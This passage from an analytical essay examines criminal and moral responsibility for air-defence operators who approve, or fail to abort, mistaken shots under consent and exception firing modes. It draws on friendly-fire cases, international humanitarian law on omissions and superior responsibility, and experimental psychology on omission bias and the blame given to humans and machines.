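Air Force Times and The War Zone report that the Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Eyer says that Hodges handed over command without being relieved for cause, although his career was finished. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes a senior official who told reporters that the Navy had taken action against "all the operators involved". The measures could range from withdrawing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but the Navy would not say which measures each operator had received.

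Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some responsibility in writing, saying he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives.

### Blame and the firing mode

| Shootdown | Who or what fired | Official judgement | Known discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
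| Tornado, March 2003 | Crew launched, probably in consent mode | Crew followed their rules; many contributory factors | None recorded in the British summary |
| White's F/A-18, April 2003 | Disputed: ordered launch or automatic launch | Two batteries and a command centre misidentified the jet | No disciplinary action |
| Gettysburg's F/A-18, December 2024 | Captain approved; Aegis setting not public | Captain most at fault; admiral should have stopped the second shot | Action against all operators involved, details withheld |

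The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg's captain both approved a shot at a friendly jet, but investigators judged them very differently. The most obvious explanation is the difference in what they could have known. The Patriot crew had little contact with other units, saw no transponder signal from the jet on their display and followed their rules. The captain could consult a strike group and, in the investigators' view, had enough information to hold fire. This difference in blame between two approvals is at least as large as any difference the firing mode might make.

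White's case would be the most useful for judging exception mode if Riggs's account were certain. Even then, Central Command's leniency would not show that people blame operators less for failing to abort, because Echo's crew may have had no time to do so. None of the three cases involves anyone quite like Operator B, who had a working abort button and enough time to use it.

The cases also differ in rank, deaths, armed service and decade, so there are more differences than cases. Official blame is also an imperfect guide to moral blame. Eyer thinks the Navy tends to sacrifice a ship's captain to head off awkward questions. An army that trained its crews to trust the software may have its own reasons for not punishing them. Inquiries usually begin after an aircraft is lost, so nobody knows how many operators have stopped a bad shot, as Alpha Battery's officers did.

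More shootdowns will help answer the question only if investigators publish the firing mode, the time available and what each person did. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), did not identify the weapon or its firing mode.

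## When the law treats a failure to stop an attack as a crime

The international rules on unlawful attacks mainly protect civilians, so they don't cover the airmen whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003. Armed forces deal with friendly fire under their own criminal and disciplinary law. To see how the international rules would treat Operator B, suppose the track is a civilian airliner instead of a friendly jet, with everything else about the two batteries unchanged.

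If Operator A approves the shot, a court can treat the approval as an attack and then ask what A knew. If Operator B fails to stop it, the court must first decide whether doing nothing can count as an attack. The answers come mostly from treaties and scholars. Marta Bo, a criminal lawyer at the Asser Institute, noted in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

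### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. The duty therefore applies during B's countdown, whether or not the attack is considered already under way.

The article makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for verifying targets, but paragraph 2(b) doesn't specify who must call an attack off. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo reports that lawyers apply it to the people who carry out an attack, and counts weapon operators among them. Bo concedes that someone could distinguish monitoring an attack from carrying it out. But the paragraph covers facts that emerge after the planning, so if it didn't bind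 the person watching the display, it might bind nobody at B's battery while the commander was asleep.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 57 binds individuals directly or only states. Bo thinks this makes little practical difference, because most countries have put the duty into their own laws, military manuals or rules of engagement. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but Bo also treats these precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

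It is less clear what "becomes apparent" requires of someone watching a screen. If it means apparent to the particular operator, then an operator who spends the watch looking at a phone never comes under the duty. A better test is what would have been apparent to an attentive person at the same console. SIPRI's *Retaining human responsibility in development and use of AWS* (2022), a report on autonomous weapon systems from a Stockholm research institute, describes a similar standard that some experts apply to precautions, which asks what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. B's display showed the airspeed and a careful operator had time to notice it, so the mistake was apparent by this standard. It probably would not have been apparent if B had needed 15 seconds to open another screen and find the airspeed.

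Doubt about a target does not make it apparent that the target is civilian. The Protocol has a separate rule that a doubtful target counts as civilian, so A should not approve the shot if A has real doubts. If B is undecided, B has doubts too, but it has not become apparent that the target is civilian, and paragraph 2(b) alone might allow B to let the countdown run. The rule on doubt should arguably cover any launch that B can still prevent, since the people on the airliner need the same protection in both modes. But SIPRI notes that some states don't accept this rule as customary law, and that nobody has settled how much doubt triggers it.

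Even a clear breach of Article 57 is not in itself a war crime, though it can make the state responsible and a prosecutor can use it as evidence. Bo, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites Knut Dörmann's view that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only if it shows an intent to attack civilians. To convict B, a prosecutor has to show that B committed the crime of unlawful attack by doing nothing.

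### Commission by omission

Bo (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines how a prosecutor could do this. The treaties make it difficult because they describe unlawful attacks as actions. The Protocol refers to making civilians the object of attack and to launching an indiscriminate attack, and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), refers to directing or launching attacks. This wording does not obviously cover someone who watches a countdown and fails to stop it. But most national legal systems recognise commission by omission, which treats people who fail to prevent a crime as having committed it if they had a legal duty and the capacity to prevent it. B could then be guilty as a principal, someone who commits the crime, rather than as an accomplice.

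The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) illustrates the doctrine with an onlooker who watches a person drown when they could easily have saved them. The example works only if the onlooker had a legal duty to help, which a lifeguard has but a passing stranger in many countries does not. For weapons, Bo borrows from national criminal law the idea of a "guarantor", who must protect others from dangerous people or objects under the guarantor's control. B's job is to supervise an exception-mode battery, which is a very dangerous object.

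The two treaties differ on omissions. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act, and Bo reads this as treating omissions as equivalent to acts. The Rome Statute's drafters considered a general provision on omissions but dropped it because they couldn't agree on its requirements. Scholars still disagree about whether this leaves the ICC able to convict anyone other than commanders for an omission. SIPRI also reports an argument that customary law permits but does not require states to punish such omissions. A national court might therefore convict B of a war crime for conduct that the ICC could not punish.

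The treaties also differ on whether an attack must cause harm to be a crime. Under the Protocol, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it causes death or serious injury, while under the Rome Statute, directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if the missile misses. The Rome Statute's rule usually makes a prosecutor's job easier, because the prosecutor need not prove what killed the victims. But it may make B harder to prosecute, because Bo says that commission by omission seems to be limited to crimes that require a result. It is fairly natural to say that B failed to prevent the passengers' deaths, but rather strained to say that B directed an attack by failing to prevent one.

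### Why Bo wants a treaty to protect the veto

A legal duty to stop an attack is not enough to convict someone who couldn't stop it. Bo quotes the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who think formal authority matters less than being able in practice to take precautions and knowing the risks. B met both conditions in the 20-second example. If three countdowns had started together, B might have had time to check only one track, on the invented timings used earlier. B could still have aborted all three shots, but without knowing that one track was an airliner, and the other two shots might have been protecting the base from real missiles. Bo therefore makes the ability to supervise, intervene in and stop an attack a precondition for this kind of responsibility, at least in some situations where armed forces are likely to use autonomous weapons.

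This protects operators from unfair convictions, but it also lets an army ensure that none of its operators ever commits a war crime by omission, by cutting the veto window to half a second or removing the abort button. Bo wants a treaty obligation to maintain human control partly for this reason. The obligation would lead to legal duties for particular people and require states to enable those people to carry them out.

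States are a long way from agreeing to this, as the November 2026 conference in Geneva showed. A badly enforced treaty could also make things worse for operators. If a state complied by fitting an abort button that nobody had time to use, operators would have a legal duty they couldn't perform and could easily become moral crumple zones. Bo's capacity requirement should prevent a conviction, but only if the court finds out what the operator could see and do in the time available.

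### What the operator must have known

A prosecutor must also prove the mental element. Under the Protocol, the attacker must have acted "wilfully". In its commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this to include recklessness (accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it) but not ordinary negligence. Under the Rome Statute, a person must have attacked civilians "intentionally", and the Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. Most scholars think this excludes recklessness. They disagree about *dolus eventualis*, a concept from civil-law countries that covers people who foresee a harmful result and reconcile themselves to it.

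Suppose three operators each let the weapon fire at the airliner. The first is certain that it is an airliner, the second thinks there is a 40 per cent chance, and the third never looked at the display. The first has the required state of mind under both treaties. The second is probably reckless, which is enough only under the Protocol. The third is at most negligent, which is not enough under either treaty.

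The table applies these tests to A and to each version of B, assuming that B had the duty and the capacity to abort.

| Operator | War crime under the Protocol? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| A knows it is an airliner and approves | Yes | Yes |
| B knows it is an airliner and lets the weapon fire | Yes, if the court accepts omissions | Uncertain |
| Undecided B suspects an airliner and accepts the risk | Probably, if the court accepts omissions | Probably not |
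| Undecided B is still checking when time runs out | Probably not | No |
| A or the willing B honestly believes it is a missile | No | No |
| Inattentive B never looks | No | No |

The firing mode matters only when the operator knows or suspects that the track is not a missile. If A and the willing B both overlook the airspeed and honestly believe that the track is a missile, neither commits a war crime.

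Whether the undecided B was reckless depends on what B was thinking as the countdown ended. B accepted the risk if the thought was "It might be an airliner, but let it go," but not if it was "I need two more seconds." Recklessness also normally requires an unjustifiable risk. If missiles were already landing on the base and B had orders to let doubtful shots proceed, a court might find the risk justified, though probably not if airliners regularly flew nearby.

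An operator in B's position who looks at the display and has doubts runs a greater risk of prosecution than one who ignores it, which gives operators a reason not to look. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating someone who deliberately looked away as having accepted the risk. They could also consider the operator's earlier decisions. An operator who took the console knowing that they couldn't stay awake may have been reckless at that point, even though they were asleep when the countdown started.

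Negligent operators can still be liable under national law. SIPRI notes that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat careless targeting as a disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could apply to some conduct in war. But negligence may be hard to prove if a confusing display or automation bias kept the operator from noticing the danger. *Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) proposes a new offence of negligently deploying autonomous weapons, but B may not have deployed one.

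### Where law and morality part

If a court convicts B through commission by omission, B is guilty of the same crime that A would have committed by approving the shot, but this doesn't show that B's conduct was morally as bad as A's. Suppose B's country punishes war crimes by omission and a neighbouring country doesn't. The same silence could be a crime in only one country, but it would be strange to think that B behaved worse there. Bo describes responsibility for omissions as a policy choice, and a legislature might have good practical reasons for imposing it, such as wanting operators to watch their displays more carefully or wanting somebody to answer for attacks that software started.

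A legal system can also treat an omission as the same crime as an act but punish it less. Section 13 of the German Criminal Code, for example, lets courts reduce the sentence when someone commits a crime by omission. People who agree that B should be convicted could therefore still disagree about reducing the sentence, depending on whether they think allowing harm, as B did, is less bad than doing it, as A did.

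An acquittal does not settle the moral question either, since an inattentive B may be seriously to blame without being a war criminal. The lack of a rule on omissions in the Rome Statute is poor evidence that its drafters considered omissions less wrong than acts, since they failed to agree on what the requirements for liability should be.

### Whose attack it was

Bo's argument assumes that B's silence has to stand in for an act of attack. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that a human being has already performed that act. Whoever employs a weapon for an attack is the one who attacks, even if software chooses the target and gets it wrong. If an ordinary missile goes off course and hits civilians, the person who fired it has still launched an attack, and the main question is what that person intended. Gaeta thinks that autonomous weapons are no different.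 (Bo later cited Gaeta for the view that it is unclear whose act such an attack is, but Gaeta raises that question only to answer it.)

This makes the shift change matter in law. On Gaeta's view, Early B may well have performed the act of attack by switching on exception mode at dawn, so a prosecutor might not need to rely on commission by omission, and its absence from the Rome Statute would matter much less. Late B took over a battery that was already in exception mode. Gaeta counts both operators and the commanders who decide on a weapon's use as possible users, but doesn't discuss a change of shift. If keeping a weapon in service counts as employing it, Late B performed the act too.

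Timing remains a problem because Early B knew nothing about the airliner when switching on the battery at dawn, and that act was long over by the time B recognised the airliner. The court would have to treat the attack as continuing until the launch, or else rely on B's failure to stop it.

Gaeta's account works better against someone who knew about the fault when they switched the weapon on. Gaeta suggests that a person who attacks with a weapon that has already hit unintended targets might be acting with intent. How widely this applies could depend on whether a court considers the risk to each flight or to all flights together. Suppose the software mistakes one airliner in 100 for a missile and the crew never catch the error. The risk to any single flight is 1 per cent, which is far from certainty. But if 300 airliners pass while the battery is in exception mode, there is about a 95 per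 cent chance that it will fire at at least one.

Gaeta applies similar reasoning to the state. Bérénice Boutin had argued that when an operator can only override an autonomous weapon, the state is linked to a breach through the conduct of the leaders who authorised the weapon and set its limits. Gaeta thinks no such causal link is needed, because whatever soldiers do with their weapons on the state's behalf counts as the state's conduct. On this view, the strike on the airliner is the state's act in both firing modes. States disagree about whether it is also unlawful. SIPRI quotes the American position that accidental harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of the law of war, and the Swiss position that states remain responsible for unlawful harm caused by malfunctions. If Switzerland is right, the passengers' families could have a claim against the state even if no individual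 was guilty.

### The commander as a superior

Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of a subordinate's crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is the Rome Statute's test for military commanders, and it covers negligence. The doctrine therefore looks like a promising basis for prosecuting a commander who left exception mode on out of habit.

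Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that superior responsibility is less useful than it looks. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias had suggested treating the weapon itself as the subordinate, since a commander can direct it, restrict it and withdraw it from the battlefield. Spadaro replies that commanders do this with every weapon. The doctrine assumes a relationship between people, in which the superior can discipline subordinates or hand them over for trial, and a commander can do neither to an air-defence battery.

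B is a human subordinate, but this often doesn't help the prosecutor. Spadaro thinks the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. If B was inattentive and committed no war crime, the commander can't be responsible for one as B's superior. Disturbingly, this is true even if the commander caused the inattention. If B misses the countdown because the commander ordered B to run two consoles, B is innocent, so the commander can't be convicted on this charge.

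Buchan and Tsagourias would avoid this by requiring only that the attack hit civilians, whether or not anybody had a guilty mind. They point out that a superior can be responsible even when the subordinate has a personal excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Dropping the guilty-mind requirement would mean convicting commanders of war crimes for negligence alone, and Spadaro thinks the doctrine already punishes superiors too heavily for their own fault.

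Prosecution becomes easier after the first mistake. If the battery shoots down an airliner on Monday because of an unknown fault, perhaps nobody has committed a crime. But the commander and the operators now know that it could happen again. An operator who lets a doubtful shot proceed on Tuesday is more likely to have accepted the risk, and the commander is more likely to be responsible for failing to prevent that operator's crime. Spadaro's examples of preventive measures include training operators in how the system can fail and how to deactivate it, collecting reports of earlier attacks, and choosing the level of automation for each mission. Returning the battery to consent mode would count as one of these measures. In serious cases, the commander might have to shut the system down until someone had fixed it. If the Patriot battery had shot down an airliner instead of the Tornado in March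 2003, American commanders would have had notice of the danger 11 days before White's death.

SIPRI mentions that a commander could also be negligent by failing to install an available software update that would make the weapon more accurate. By Spadaro's reasoning, this would make the commander responsible as a superior only if a subordinate then committed a war crime.

### The programmer

Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?*, begins with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The operator, who was there to supervise the car, was allegedly streaming television. Safety investigators found failings by both the operator and Uber, but prosecutors charged the operator and dropped the criminal investigation into Uber. Bo thinks this reflects a general tendency to blame users instead of programmers. Gaeta gives another example, a Tesla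 driver convicted in California after a crash in Autopilot mode killed two people. Both drivers were in much the same position as B, but prosecutors in such cases can often rely on negligence.

Bo would hold programmers criminally responsible for risks they could understand and foresee, if dealing with those risks was part of their job. If tests had shown that the battery's software confused slow aircraft with missiles, and a programmer responsible for fixing this did nothing, the programmer would have had control over the risk in Bo's sense. The answer might be different if another company had secretly mislabelled the training data, or if an enemy had fed the battery false signals in a way nobody could have expected.

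A programmer who worked in peacetime has a further defence, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Gaeta thinks this rules out liability for most programmers. Bo argues that a programmer's control continues after the programming is finished, because its effects appear when somebody uses the weapon. Gaeta's objection is persuasive for an engineer who finished the classification software five years before the war, but much weaker for one who sends out a faulty update during the fighting, knowing that the batteries are next to an air route.

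The prosecutor could instead charge the programmer with helping someone else commit a war crime. But the Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a programmer who was trying to stop missiles had no such purpose, even if the work was careless. Gaeta raises the possibility of using Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. If that duty also bound the individuals involved, a serious failure to carry it out might be a crime.

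### Heller and Bo on honest mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks critics make too much of these accountability gaps. According to Bo's 2025 reply, Heller points out that soldiers already kill civilians without committing crimes, for example when they attack a vehicle they honestly believe is an enemy tank, or when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions. Heller argues that the gaps count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than those with human soldiers. He also expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets, which would make such deaths rarer.

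Bo agrees that there is already a gap, but doesn't accept that it is inevitable. Calling a death a mistake can hide failures in how an armed force chooses its targets. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame a bad casualty estimate on pressure from the commander, while the commander blames the information in the estimate. Bo also thinks comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading, because people choose the data that train the software and the software then shapes what people decide, so both contribute to many errors. There are also no good statistics on how often people make targeting mistakes.

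Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions as people move into supervisory jobs, and worries that courts will hold operators responsible even when they had little control. B would be at obvious risk of this.

Bo's objection matters less if we compare two firing modes that use the same software and operators. In the invented example, the software labelled 100 friendly aircraft as missiles, and the system fired at 10 of them in consent mode and 30 in exception mode. If these were airliners, the 10 shots in consent mode were probably not war crimes, because the operators had wrongly judged the aircraft hostile. Exception mode adds 20 shots fired when the operator was undecided or inattentive, and most of those probably wouldn't be war crimes either. By Heller's own test, exception mode could make the gap up to three times as large, although it also stopped 20 more real threats in the same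 example.

If better software mislabelled only a third as many airliners, exception mode would fire at about 10 and consent mode at about three. Heller could reply that 10 is no more than consent mode fires at with the present software, but an army with the better software could also use it in consent mode.

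## Whom people blame for acts and for missed interventions

Regardless of the law, the people who judge a shootdown may blame Operators A and B differently. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, a tendency called omission bias. The word "bias" implies that the tendency is a mistake, but some researchers dispute that it is one.

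### The tennis player who kept quiet

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students stories in which someone does harm either by acting or by staying silent. In one story, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a much better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. Depending on the ending, John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or fails to warn Ivan, who orders the dressing himself. John has the same motive in each case, but 65 per cent of the students rated his silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one student rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness wants the police to charge the wrong driver, and either lies to them or tells them nothing. 68 per cent of the students thought silence was less bad than lying. Among students who drew the distinction, the average gap was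 about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

A follow-up with 36 people resembled the case of the two batteries more closely. This time John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted, so John says nothing. He is like the willing B, who would have pressed "approve" at A's console. Thirty-three participants thought John's intention was the same in both endings, and only 10 of them still thought recommending the dressing was more immoral than saying nothing. The follow-up also changed the wording of the question and left out what happened to Ivan, so clearer intentions may not explain the whole drop. But the result suggests that much of the leniency towards silence comes from doubt about what the silent person wanted.

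In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the original experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants still rated the acts as more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the other. This means that someone who read about the act would rate it more harshly than someone who read about the omission roughly 63 per cent of the time. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77.

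Participants in the 2020 replication also thought that the people who acted had intended the harm more than those who didn't act, even though the stories described what everyone was thinking. An investigator after a shootdown is in a similar position, judging one operator with no matching case for comparison. Any leniency towards B would therefore rest partly on a guess about B's state of mind.

Spranca and colleagues also looked for features that make omissions seem less bad, such as whether the harm would have happened in the person's absence. In their example, a soldier hopes a radio message won't arrive because he wants to avoid a mission. In one version, the antenna is pointing the wrong way and he leaves it there. In another, he is blocking the antenna with his body and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 participants thought the second was worse. The firing modes differ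 in the same way, because if nobody is at the console, A's pilot lives and B's pilot dies. Bennett called this kind of reasoning a muddle, but about half of these participants seem to have used it.

The experiment also included a car rolling down a hill, much like Bennett's vehicle. Eighteen of the 27 thought moving a rock out of the car's path was worse than failing to put one there. Only nine thought pushing the car was worse than moving the rock. Most people therefore seem to put removing a barrier closer to doing harm than to allowing it. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, argue from their own experiments that people recognise enabling as a separate category, and treat it differently when deciding who owes compensation. These results suggest that people would blame A somewhat less if A's button only clears a last check than if it sends the launch signal,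 but would still blame A more than B. In practice, few observers would know which of the two the button does.

### A duty to watch and a record of the choice

Unlike John, who had no job that required him to warn Ivan, B has been posted to a console to stop bad shots. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers, or whether one was the other's superior. People generally thought that lying was worse than deliberately withholding the truth, but the gap was smaller for people in more responsible roles, whom participants seemed to judge more by the outcome and less by how it came about. B's duty to watch should therefore bring judgements of B closer to judgements of A.

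It is hard to say how much closer. Being someone's friend is very different from having a post with written orders, and Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) complain that researchers have not systematically tested how social roles affect moral judgement. Under the orders, B is also expected to stay silent during most engagements. Observers may see that silence as neglect if they think of B as a lifeguard, or as obedience if they think of B as a soldier following a procedure.

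The battery's log could matter even more. In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) suggest that people judge omissions less harshly because omissions leave little evidence of wrongdoing, and accusing someone without evidence can be risky. They tested this with stories in which someone could rescue a victim but instead pressed a button that clearly had no effect. Participants judged these people as harshly as those who had directly caused a death. The blog post *Fun With Causality and Morality* compares Doug, who presses a useless button in a train control room, with someone who walks in and does nothing. Neither affects the person on the tracks, but Doug seems far more culpable.

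An exception-mode log normally looks the same whether B was willing, undecided or inattentive. Suppose a designer added a button labelled "let it fire" that recorded B's decision without affecting the countdown. A willing B who pressed it would contribute no more to the launch than one who did nothing. But if DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban are right, people would blame the B who pressed it about as much as they would blame A. A button labelled "seen" would have a weaker effect on blame, because an undecided B might press it and keep checking the airspeed.

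Such a button would help investigators, but operators might avoid it if they expected silence to attract less blame.

### A game with a 15-second timer

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, tested whether people use silence in this way. Their game worked much like exception mode. One player owned a dollar, and another had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer took the whole dollar, gave the taker 85 cents and destroyed the rest. Letting the time run out was worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

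When nobody could punish them, 28 per cent of takers let the timer run out, which left them with 85 cents. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from their winnings, 51 per cent did. The third players deducted an average of 14.4 cents for letting the timer run out and 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents, so after punishment those who let it run out ended up about a cent better off. In a follow-up, takers could get the 85 cents only by deliberately choosing that outcome, and the average deduction for it was 29.9 cents, about twice as much as when the timer produced it.

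The owners, however, rated letting the timer run out at 4.4 on a seven-point scale of wrongness and taking 90 cents at 4.6, and the difference was not significant. If shootdowns followed the same pattern, the pilot's family would see little difference between A and B, while an outside investigator would be more lenient towards B.

The researchers conclude that people choose omissions to avoid punishment. The threat of punishment may instead have given takers more to think about, so that more of them ran out of time. Those takers would be like the undecided B. The game was also played for less than a dollar, and nobody's life was at risk. Still, it shows a problem that consent mode avoids. An operator in exception mode who wants to fire at a doubtful track can do so by not intervening, and may expect less punishment for it.

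### When a car and its driver both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied supervision of a machine more directly. They described cars with a primary driver and a secondary driver, who watches and should correct any errors. Either could be a human or a machine. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve away. B's failure to abort is a missed intervention, because the software has made a mistake and B doesn't correct it.

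In the first study, 786 Americans rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. After a bad intervention, they mostly blamed whoever had swerved, whether human or machine. After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, the combined ratings of blame and causation were about 17 points higher for humans than for machines on a 100-point scale.

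The researchers trace this gap to lower ratings for machines that share control with a human. A machine in primary control scored 68 when another machine supervised it, but 57.2 when a human did. A supervising machine also scored lower, at 53.4, when the primary driver was human. The machines behaved identically in all these cases. In a second study, a fully automated car with no supervisor scored 75.6, and a machine supervised by a human scored 59.5.

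If people judge weapons in the same way, putting B at the console will protect the software's makers from some of the blame for its mistakes. Awad and colleagues similarly warn that juries may be too lenient towards car manufacturers. The drop from 68 to 57.2 resembles the moral crumple zone, but it shows only that people blamed the machine less, not that they blamed its supervisor more. Participants rated each driver separately, so blame did not have to pass from one to the other. Some of the drop may be reasonable, because a company that built both machines would have failed twice in the fully automated pair and only once in the mixed one.

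The gap in blame between humans and machines also varied widely between studies. It was about 11 points among online workers who read about the crash, presented as a newspaper story, but only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans given the same materials. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a 17-point gap from a jury. The representative study included only cars shared by a human and a machine, so it did not test whether a human supervisor reduces a machine's blame.

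People sometimes blame machines more than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants did so when given descriptions of crashes in which either a human or a machine was driving alone. They also assigned less blame when the situation was more difficult. In the larger of two studies, with 317 people, average blame per crash was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. This suggests that observers may blame B less if B has three countdowns to handle at once, provided they know about the other two.

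### From cars to weapons

Awad and colleagues suspect that their results apply to other work that people share with machines, including military work, but leave the question open. The biggest obstacle to applying them here is that no car in the study waits for a driver's approval before hitting someone, so the experiment has a counterpart for B but none for A. Its closest comparison of an act with an omission is between a human supervisor who wrongly swerves and one who wrongly fails to swerve. The first study's regressions imply scores of about 85 for the supervisor who swerves and 76 for the one who doesn't. But in the swerving case only the supervisor made a mistake, while A and B both go along with the software's mistake.

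The bad intervention resembles another mistake B could make, aborting a shot at a real missile. If people blame that more than letting a bad shot proceed, an unsure operator has a reason not to abort. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might similarly learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the machine gets the blame.

B is also under orders, whereas a driver usually chose the car and was going somewhere in it. The car studies have nobody like the commander, who decides that the machine will act by default and sends someone else to supervise it. Cars aren't built to hit people, so a crash is more obviously a malfunction than a missile launch is.

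In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019), participants read about a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child at risk. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system either launched the strike or cancelled it and so risked a terrorist attack. Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but their blame for the machines did not differ in the same way. The researchers think this is because people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, whose approval can justify a launch.

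By the same reasoning, people might excuse B for letting the weapon carry out a decision the commander made when switching on exception mode. They might also excuse A if the commander had ordered A to approve anything labelled "missile". But the drone pilot faced a dilemma about a real enemy, and cancelling had an obvious downside. A and B are dealing with a friendly aircraft mistaken for a threat, and observers who know that may find it hard to see how anyone could have justified the shot.

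### Is a common judgement good evidence?

If most people blame B less than A, operators can expect an inquiry to do the same. Whether people's judgments are also evidence of what B deserves depends on why they make them.

Cushman and Young (2011) attribute the different treatment of acts and omissions to non-moral judgements about what caused the harm and what the person intended. The tennis experiment fits this explanation well. Of the 26 students who judged John's silence more leniently and clearly explained their views on causation, 22 said that he played a bigger causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this was a good reason to judge him more harshly.

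Spranca and colleagues think those students were wrong, because John could have changed the outcome in both cases and that is what matters. Supporters of Foot's account would reply that the students had noticed a real difference, because the recommendation is part of the sequence that made Ivan ill and the silence isn't. The experiment can't settle this, since both sides agree about what the students thought and disagree about whether they were right.

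Spranca and colleagues also suggest how the mistake could arise. Harmful acts usually involve worse intentions than harmful omissions, so judging them more harshly is a good rule of thumb. People then apply the rule even when the intentions are the same, like a student who uses the formula for the area of a parallelogram, base times height, on a trapezoid. They add that the rule is convenient, because people who are responsible only for what they do needn't worry about whom they fail to help.

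DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban object to calling the pattern an error, since choosing an omission can be a clever way to avoid punishment. But that doesn't make B less blameworthy, any more than wearing gloves makes a burglar less blameworthy. If people are lenient towards omissions because the evidence is usually weak, their leniency is sensible when an investigator can't tell whether B was willing. It isn't a reason to blame B less when B is known to have been willing.

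On reflection, people seem less likely to abandon the distinction between acts and omissions than the distinction between more and less direct force. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people often reject a factor once they realise that it influenced them. One participant, who had judged pushing a man more harshly than a less direct use of force, admitted that the difference was "hard to justify now". Spranca and colleagues paid their students by the hour, showed them the endings together and asked for written reasons, but about two-thirds still distinguished between acts and omissions.

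Moral judgements can also depend on how a choice is worded, which almost nobody would defend as a reason to judge it differently. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles, examined the effect of describing the same choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations when different people saw each description, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The uncorrected figure is about as large as the omission effect, though this doesn't show that the difference between acts and omissions is as irrelevant as wording. A report saying B "let the defences work" might therefore get a different response from one saying B "failed to save the pilot".

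So how people commonly assign blame is rather weak evidence of how much blame someone deserves. The same doubts apply to philosophers' reactions to Smith and Jones or to Bob and the boulder, so the doubts don't favour either side. Judgements deserve more weight when people know what the operator was thinking and can compare the two cases directly. The second tennis experiment came closest to this. Of the 33 people who thought John's intentions were the same whether he spoke or stayed silent, 23 saw no moral difference between the two. That is some support for blaming A and the willing B equally, though John had no weapon and no duty to watch.

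### An experiment with two batteries

None of these experiments compares the two firing modes. One that did would describe the same mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft in both modes, with the same display, 20-second limit and death. It would also have to match the operators' states of mind, for example like this:

| State of mind | Consent mode | Exception mode |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the aircraft is friendly | Approves | Lets the countdown run |
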